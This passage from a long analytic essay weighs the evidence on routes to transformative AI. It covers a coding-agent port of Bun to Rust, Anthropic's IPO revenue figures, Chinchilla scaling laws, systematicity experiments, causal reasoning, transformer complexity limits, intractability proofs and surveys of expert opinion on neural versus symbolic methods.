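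Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he is not neutral. But Bun's code is public, and anyone can run its tests. The larger reservation is that porting suits agents unusually well. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and its tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. A company that wants a new product has to decide what the product should do before it can write such tests.

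### Do coding agents count as neurosymbolic?

Marcus thinks coding agents vindicate neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed to models' gains when they could write code and run it in an interpreter. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 interview, reports his view that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, while still publicly claiming that scaling alone will work.

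A defender of deep learning can reply that nobody wrote rules telling Claude which file to open, which error to fix first or how to fix it. The network learned all of that, much as a person learns to use a calculator. Nobody gave it the grammar of programming languages either, yet the code it writes is nearly always grammatical. And if running a program is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the label covers almost all software that contains a network, including a phone app that identifies birds, and is of very little use in deciding how to build AI.

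The second objection is too broad because it overlooks how a compiler differs from other software. Rust's compiler reasons from explicit rules and can establish that ordinary Rust code is free of whole classes of memory error. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must ensure part of this safety. Delvecchio and colleagues' definition requires a network to work with solvers, logical rules or similar structures, so an agent that uses this compiler plausibly qualifies, while the bird app does not.

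In the shop example, the network is in control and calls the compiler, which is Kautz's sixth type. In the Bun port, workflows used Claude as a subroutine, so the port also resembles his second type, which includes AlphaGo. But Claude had written or edited many of those workflows at Sumner's request. When a network writes the symbolic program that directs copies of the same network, it is unclear which one is in control.

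Marcus is right that the products are hybrids, which is evidence against expecting an LLM alone to do the work. It does not support the stronger claim that people must build an explicit world model into the core of the system, since a coding agent has no such model beyond the code and tests it works with. In the interview, Marcus said that general intelligence still requires better world models and better reasoning about time and space, which he expects to take at least a decade.

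### Changing one part at a time

Running the same model in different harnesses shows how much the harness matters. *SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, counting a bug as fixed if the changed program passed the project's tests. The model fixed 11 percent of the bugs with an ordinary command line and 18 percent with an interface designed for LLMs. That interface included a checker that rejected edits with syntax errors. Removing the checker lowered the success rate to 15 percent, so this explicit component helped, though the difference was only nine bugs.

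The same group later released mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives every model the same plain command line. With this harness, GPT-4o fixed about 22 percent of a different selection of 500 bugs, and Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 74 percent. The gain came from the model, though some of it may reflect familiarity, because the projects are public and the later model could have seen the fixes in training. The gap is still much larger than the one between harnesses in the 2024 experiment. On longer tasks, where an agent has to keep track of its work, the harness may matter at least as much as the model. It made a large difference in the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example.

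Both comparisons leave the explicit tools in place, because a model with a command line can still run the program and its tests. Xinyun Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such tools more directly in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023). Letting models see test results and revise their code raised accuracy by up to 12 percent on short programming tasks, including translation from C++ to Python. Short tasks probably understate the benefit, since a model has a fair chance of getting a ten-line function right the first time.

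The Bun port comes close to such a test on a large program. During the first translation, Sumner barred the agents from running the compiler because it was too slow. Two reviewers had checked every line, yet "absolutely none of it worked". The 16,000 errors that followed amount to one for every 33 lines of the original Zig. This exaggerates how bad the translation was, because one mistake can cause several errors, and many appeared only when Sumner divided the program into about 100 components. The agents repaired the code quickly, so most of it was evidently sound. But a program this size has to be right almost everywhere before it runs. With the models of May 2026, the neural network wrote nearly all the code, but the agents needed the compiler and tests to turn it into a working program.

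### What companies pay

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence of how much money coding agents earn. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $41 million for 2023, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports $4.59 billion for 2025. The quarterly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction, using the half-year operating loss in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

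| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones, so the 2025 figure is better supported than those in the table. Most of the widely reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their recorded cost rose with the company's value. The operating results are a better guide to the business. They are close to break-even, although growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

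Coding accounts for an unknown but probably large share of this revenue. The investor site Inter Capital reports that Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, which would be about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. That figure excludes other companies' coding tools that run on Claude. Business users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the money comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers training their models on Claude's answers.

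At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, or 0.06 percent of world output. Karnofsky's second test is whether AI could do work that earns more than half of the world's wages. If wages are about half of world output, that threshold is roughly $30 trillion a year. Revenue understates the work done, because AI may cost much less than the people it replaces. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, Sumner's estimate for Bun implies that each dollar spent on Claude bought work that would have cost four to five dollars in labour. Applying a ratio of five to all of Anthropic's revenue gives $340 billion, or about 1 percent of the threshold. That estimate is generous, since much of what customers pay for does not replace anyone's work. Competitors' sales would raise the total, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold. However, Karnofsky's test concerns what AI could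 do, and companies may be slow to adopt it. Current sales therefore show that a transformation has not happened yet, but they do not rule out that the technology is capable of one.

### More code than software

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or show how much of the code reached users without human changes. The numbers come from internal records that no outsider has verified, and Anthropic benefits from high numbers because it sells Claude.

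Even if the figures are exact, the amount of code is a poor measure of what it achieves. The Bun port was valuable, but the more than a million lines it added in 11 days were meant to do the same things as the program did before.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity much more than the output of finished software. One likely reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose it takes 40 percent of the time needed for a new release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it with users and getting approval. If AI makes the writing 45 times faster and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to

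0.6 + 0.4/45 ≈ 0.61

of what it was, so a team can produce about 64 percent more releases. Infinitely fast writing would raise this only to 67 percent. Further gains have to come from the other 60 percent. Agents already do some of that work, since in the Bun port they also did most of the reviewing and debugging. Deciding what customers need is harder to hand over, because no compiler can report that a product is useless.

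The largest effect of coding agents may be on AI research itself. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Claude helps to run experiments, prepare training data and evaluate new models, which it calls "closing the loop". thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this the core of the business plan. If each model makes the next one arrive sooner, present revenue is a poor guide to what agents will do in a few years. But the bottleneck in the calculation above applies to research too. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but researchers still have to wait for the result if the experiment needs three weeks on thousands of processors. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

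## Theoretical arguments for and against each approach

AI companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing expect more computation to keep producing better systems. One well-known argument supports that expectation, and four others give reason to doubt it. Some of these doubts apply equally to neural networks, symbolic AI and probabilistic AI.

| Argument | Systems it concerns |
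|---|---|
| General methods that use more computation beat built-in knowledge | all AI |
| Networks cannot reliably recombine what they have learned | neural networks in general |
| Watching the world cannot settle what an action would do | any system that learns only from passive data, and text-trained models in particular |
| A network of fixed depth can do only so much in one pass | transformers, whether they process text or anything else |
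| Learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable | every method that learns from examples |

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, historically, building human knowledge into AI programs has helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but the gains have later leveled off. The built-in knowledge may even get in the way, because it complicates a method and makes it less able to use extra computation. The price of computation falls exponentially, so researchers have far more of it within slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks use only convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few similar assumptions.

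Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that scale with computing power, search and learning, although people often quote it as a case for neural networks. His first example is Deep Blue, in which learning played little part. The lesson therefore counts against Cyc's millions of hand-written assertions but not against SAT solvers, which gain from both faster hardware and better search. It would also favour a program synthesiser that tries millions of candidate programs, as long as people do not have to write most of its vocabulary by hand.

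The best reply to Sutton is that the successes also had knowledge built in. He says researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries. AlphaFold 2 had the geometry of triangles and the symmetry of rotation built in, and it beat every rival. AlphaFold 3 dropped the special treatment of rotation, as Sutton would predict, but kept the triangle geometry. He seems to be right that systems are moving towards less built-in knowledge, but a laboratory that needs an answer within three years may still do better by building knowledge in.

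The argument also assumes that a lack of computation is what limits researchers. In some fields the limit is data, and cheaper processors do not make a clinical trial, for example, produce data any faster. Where examples stay scarce, as when a system must learn handwritten characters from only five alphabets, a model designed by hand can outperform deep learning for years.

### What a scaling law predicts

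Sutton does not estimate how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Scaling laws do, for one narrow measure. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this equation to the results, with constants as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports them:

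L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. No model of this kind could get a loss below the first constant, because text is partly unpredictable.

The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The second term, which depends on parameters, is then 0.085, and the third, which depends on data, is 0.142, so the predicted loss is 1.921. Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.3392, or 0.79, and lowers the loss to 1.903. Doubling the data as well lowers it to 1.877. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling both requires four times the computation, but it reduces perplexity only from 6.8 to 6.5.

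Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much computation, with the larger gain for larger models.

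The equation's exact constants are less certain than the recommended ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-fitted the equation to 240 data points and got significantly different values. Three of the five constants were individually compatible with the originals, so the disagreement lies mainly in the floor and the exponent for data. Fitting such curves is also delicate. The standard procedure starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the grid's limits are only a rule of thumb. However, the 20 to 1 ratio hardly changed when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculated it with three sets of figures for the models' sizes, which differed by up to 15.2 percent. Predictions about models thousands of times larger call for more caution because they depend on the disputed floor.

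A lower loss does not guarantee a better product. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens to 1 parameter only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also includes the cost of answering customers' questions, and finds that a company expecting many requests should train a smaller model for longer.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, while the value of a piece of work may depend on a few of them. Suppose one token in 100 is decisive, and a task contains 100 decisive tokens. If the model's probability of getting each of these right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average loss falls by only about 0.001, but the chance of getting the whole task right rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37 percent. An equal fall in loss from better predictions of a newspaper's style might be worth nothing. The equation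 omits reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which produced many of the later gains, and how quickly companies can reorganise their work.

### Can networks recombine what they know?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different doubt about neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it automatically because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other. If a network were reliably systematic, they argued, it would be because it implemented a symbolic system, and the symbols would then explain its thinking.

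Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the first part of this argument in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands. The right response to "walk twice", for example, is WALK WALK. A network got more than 99 percent of commands right when the researchers chose the test commands at random. They then trained it on "jump" by itself and on longer commands with the other verbs, and it got about 1 percent right on commands such as "jump twice". A program with the rule "*x* twice means do *x* two times" could not fail in this way.

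In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer could learn to be systematic through meta-learning, or practice at learning new tasks. Each practice puzzle had its own invented language. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "wif fep" three green circles, then "dax fep" means three red circles. The words mean something else in the next puzzle, so the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to learn how meanings combine. After training, it was about as accurate as people on new puzzles, made similar mistakes, and got more than 99 percent right on the "jump" test. But it failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer responses than it had practised.

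Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters can point out that training produced this ability and the network's design did not guarantee it. That is a fair point about why human thought is systematic. An engineer mainly needs to know whether training can produce the ability reliably, and studies of networks' internals now provide some evidence on this.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, an open LLM from Meta, as it worked out abstract rules from examples. Such a problem might be "sun cup sun, hat pen …", where the first three words follow the pattern ABA and the right continuation is "hat". They found three kinds of attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions:

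1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace words with their roles. The second "sun" becomes an A because it matches the first word.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work out that the next role is also A.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads look up which word has the role A in the new sequence, and find "hat".

Programs use variables in much the same way, but nobody programmed these into Llama. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have also found discrete internal states in LLMs doing arithmetic with long numbers.

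Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out where symbolic mechanisms come from. Without changing the words, they replaced the network's internal activity pattern for role A at the third word with the pattern for role B. A network that relies on abstract roles should then answer "pen". The flip rate is the share of answers that switch in this way.

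| What varied in the training data | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row shows that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't establish whether a network has learned a rule or a shortcut. When every word always had the same role, the networks still got nearly all the standard test questions right, because they could learn which words were As and which were Bs. But networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Some networks with small vocabularies did switch from a shortcut to abstract roles, but only after training continued long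 after their accuracy stopped improving.

The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach full accuracy. Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a second task, where the network had to remember which description belonged to which name.

This evidence weakens the case for building symbols in by hand. It also partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks that generalised best did so with something that works like symbols. But the small networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three mechanisms and applied the rule differently. They also needed many thousands of examples to learn two rules that a programmer could write in two lines. Researchers do not yet know whether LLMs use such mechanisms in most of their reasoning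 or only in neat puzzles.

### Watching and acting

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, argues that passive observation cannot by itself settle what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose half of all patients take a certain drug. Of those who take it, 80 percent recover, compared with 40 percent of the others. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

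- The drug works, and raises any patient's chance of recovery from 40 to 80 percent.
- The drug does nothing. Half the patients have a mild form of the illness, from which 80 percent recover anyway, and they are the ones who take the drug.

If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 80 percent would recover in the first case and 60 percent in the second. Pearl writes this recovery rate as P(recovery | do(drug)) to distinguish it from P(recovery | drug), the rate among people who happen to take the drug, which is 80 percent in both cases. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same records.

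Nobody seriously disputes this mathematics, and it is hard to deny that a machine doing science must be able to answer such questions. The argument's weak point is the premise that LLMs cannot learn to answer them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classes this premise as a claim about learning, because large networks can in principle represent almost any mechanism, including a causal one. The paper puts Yann LeCun's argument that text-trained models lack a model of the world in the same category. Neither argument rules out networks that learn from video, robots or their own experiments.

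The strongest reply for text-trained models is that text, unlike the patient records, includes reports of randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who receives a drug. An LLM can therefore learn the results of other people's interventions. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others, including that smoking causes cancer.

A system may learn how to answer new questions by reading about old experiments, even if those experiments don't contain the answers. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents only to imitate an expert that first experimented and then used what it had discovered. When the agents could act for themselves, they ran experiments and found causal links that had never appeared in their training data. A coding agent does something similar when it changes one line and reruns the test to see whether the bug is gone.

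Pearl's argument is strongest against systems that learn passively from records of a single process, such as learned weather models, which became unreliable when researchers simulated warmer oceans. It is weaker against LLMs, and weaker still against agents that can run their own tests.

The argument does not favour probabilistic AI as such, because a Bayesian program with only the patient records would have the same problem unless someone added an assumption about who takes the drug. An advantage of an explicit causal model is that a doctor can see and question this assumption.

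### What a transformer can do in one pass

Some critics compare LLMs to the word-counting models that IBM used for speech recognition. Guerzhoy points out that such a model, which looks at a fixed number of words, cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. Transformers can do much more, but theorists have found a limit on them too.

An LLM produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, a transformer processes every position at once, which makes it fast to train but leaves it few steps that can build on each other. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer whose internal numbers have realistic precision can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute. Such a circuit consists of gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of the inputs are true", and it can grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper. The class of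 problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any real model uses.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Suppose a model receives a long list of flights in random order and has to say whether any series of them leads from Oslo to Lima. Under standard but unproven assumptions, no constant-depth threshold circuit can do this for lists of every length. A transformer with many layers may handle short routes, but it will fail if the list is long enough.

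The result changes if the model can write down intermediate steps. It can list the cities with direct flights from Oslo, then those with flights from these cities, and so on. Everything it writes becomes input for the next pass, so a longer text allows more steps in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects the main results, which assume slightly different idealised versions of attention:

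| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | everything an ordinary algorithm can do in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Up to some fixed power of n | exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm |
| No limit | anything that any computer can compute |

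For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so in this theory a few words of working add nothing, while a page can add a lot. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes the polynomial result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. *Let Me Think!* adds that one long chain of reasoning can do as much as exponentially many short ones. On some problems, then, asking a model the same question many times and taking a vote is no substitute for letting it reason longer.

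The planning tests are consistent with this theory, since the reasoning model GPT-5 solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so the theory may explain only part of the gap. The extra steps do not have to be text. AlphaFold 2 feeds its prediction back through the network, and AlphaZero's search calls its network many times for each move. The limit is a good reason to give a transformer more sequential steps, but it does not show that those steps must follow hand-written rules.

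Even if a network can represent a solution, training may not find it. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether any weights classify a set of examples correctly is NP-complete, even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that this result concerns the worst case, so the training problems people meet in practice need not be hard. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle huge formulas from chip design.

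### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

The most sweeping claim is that no practical method could ever learn human-like behaviour from data. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present it as a mathematical theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program, within a given length limit, that produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, a random choice would succeed 1 percent of the time, and the program would have to do only slightly better.

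The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that has no fast solution.

1. The known hard problem, from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara, concerns strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. With 100 bits, the best score in the second case might be 50.1 percent. The task is to determine which case applies.
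2. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. We give it Hirahara's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. We test the resulting program on new strings. If it clearly beats a coin, the first case applies. If repeated attempts never do, the second case applies.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Since that is impossible under standard assumptions, no such method exists.

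Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. Hirahara's strings can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while Ingenia's examples come from people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could use that structure to learn from people without being able to learn from arbitrary strings.

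Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. If we replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step of the proof still holds. The proof would then show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

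A defender of the published proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption methods whose results look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour would then include some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and that the written steps would make them much easier to learn. His objection seems decisive against the proof, which establishes only that some sources of data are unlearnable, as computer scientists already knew. He does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable.

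If the proof did work, it would not favor the rivals of deep learning. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia "any means or methods" and require only that the programs can be at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines. The proof would therefore also rule out program synthesis and Bayesian learning from the same examples. It is less clear whether it covers a hand-written system such as Cyc, because Cyc's developers also drew on their own understanding of the world. But van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineering human-level cognition is infeasible in general, so they do not offer Cyc as an alternative.

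Guerzhoy (2026) raises a further difficulty for their broader conclusion. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced human minds. If producing human minds is intractable, either a famous conjecture in computer science is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is suggestive but does not refute their conclusion, since evolution did not have to match a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance.

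According to the blog post *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), three of the same researchers had earlier argued, with Todd Wareham, that inferring people's mental processes from their behaviour is intractable even with perfect data. They accept that cognitive science must therefore be slow. But the field does make progress, which again suggests that worst-case hardness is compatible with success on the problems people care about.

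Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that rigorous tests will always reveal large differences between AI systems and people. This prediction is hard to check, because they take any apparent similarity as a sign that the test was not critical enough. It also matters less for transformative AI than for cognitive science, because transformative AI does not have to think like a person. For example, a mathematical proof accepted by the proof checker Lean is valid even if the reasoning behind it is strange.

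## What experts and forecasters expect

Theoretical arguments have not settled which approach will lead to transformative AI, so forecasters also rely on the judgement of people in the field. Most surveys ask these people only when advanced AI will arrive, but two also asked which methods will produce it.

### Surveys about methods

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report answers they collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 of the 549 people they contacted. The respondents came from two conferences, the Greek AI association and a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked them to imagine a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked which "research approaches … might contribute the most" to building it. Respondents did not rank the 17 options but could tick as many as they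 liked. These are some of the results, grouped by topic:

| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
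| No method at all | 17.8% |

LLMs combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and each of these options got ticks from well under half of the respondents. A tick was a weak endorsement, since the average respondent ticked nearly five options. Some respondents also seem to have answered inconsistently. Almost 18 percent said no method would ever contribute, yet only 4 percent answered "never" when asked by what year such a machine would be as likely as not to exist.

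The median answer to that question was 2040. Müller and Bostrom wondered whether people who favoured certain methods would give later dates, but found no relevant correlation. Either opinions about methods had little influence on the dates, or 170 people were too few to reveal an effect.

A larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students and two thirds worked mainly in universities. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

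Journalists often reported this result more narrowly than the question was worded. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applies it to LLMs, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* applies it to neural networks alone. The question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, so respondents could answer "unlikely" whether they expected a better kind of neural network to succeed or wanted to return to logic. Reasoning models were also new at the time of the survey, and respondents may have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included them.

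AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half. But only slightly more than 55 percent of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this majority was about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear what "half" would mean. For example, the coding agents that translated Bun could not have produced a working program without a compiler, even though the compiler may have done very little of the computing.

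No newer survey of similar size seems to have asked about methods. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that result concerns the pace of development rather than its methods. The closest recent evidence is a report by 12 experts for AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. According to the summary in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), scaling produced the main advances of the past five years, but it is running short of good new data and has become too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Most of these changes could happen within deep learning. The panel's chairman, Michael Wooldridge, also served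 on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

### What the critics want to build

Yann LeCun doubts LLMs but not neural networks. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he was still saying in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the design he favours, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. A robot can use it like this:

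1. One network turns the current camera image into a vector, and does the same for a picture of the goal.
2. Another network predicts what the vector will be after various movements of the arm.
3. The robot chooses the movements whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It makes the first movement, takes a new image and repeats the process.

Training reduces the distance between the predicted vector and the one that follows. A network could make that distance zero by giving every image the same vector, so the designers have to add something to prevent this.

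Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025 and reported that a robot using it picked up objects it had never seen before and put them down elsewhere, with success rates of 65 to 80 percent. This is useful for robotics, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can do the office and research work that LLMs already do. Transformer notes that planning with world models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

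Richard Sutton also accepts neural networks and objects to how LLMs learn. Most of what they know comes from text that people wrote, and their weights normally stay fixed once users have them. He wants agents to keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. One method for this is temporal difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The agent estimates the value V of each situation s, and after moving to a new situation s′ and receiving a reward r, it updates the estimate:

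V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ is the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the agent values its situation at 0.5, receives no reward and reaches a situation it values at 0.7. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the agent raises the first value to 0.52 without waiting for the task to end.

Ordinary networks gradually lose their ability to learn when they are trained on one task after another. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image classification tasks, and accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline. This removes one obstacle to Sutton's plan, but it falls far short of a general agent.

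LeCun and Sutton both reject Gary Marcus's proposal to add explicit symbols to neural networks. LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with how networks learn, and Sutton told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. Marcus replies that researchers have explored only a tiny part of what neurosymbolic AI could be. IBM supports the approach as a route to AGI.

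The best results for Marcus's side often show that hybrid systems need less data. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92 percent with a hundredth as many. But these scenes contain simple balls and cubes, which are easy to describe in symbols. Leslie Kaelbling, who supervised Mao, supports using symbols only where they help and thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

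### What the laboratories expect

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the most confident defenders of the current approach. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he is "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. He argues that better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries things out. By AGI he means a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly. This leaves out building, nursing and farm work, so whether it would meet Karnofsky's second test depends on how much of the world's wages go to computer-based tasks.

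Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that he expected someone to find a new architecture that would be as big an improvement as transformers were. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calls this a significant retreat, since Altman had claimed 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman did retreat from the idea that existing designs only need to be scaled up, but he did not say that AGI depends on the new architecture. He also did not move towards Marcus's own view, because transformers replaced an earlier type of neural network and Altman was predicting a better network.

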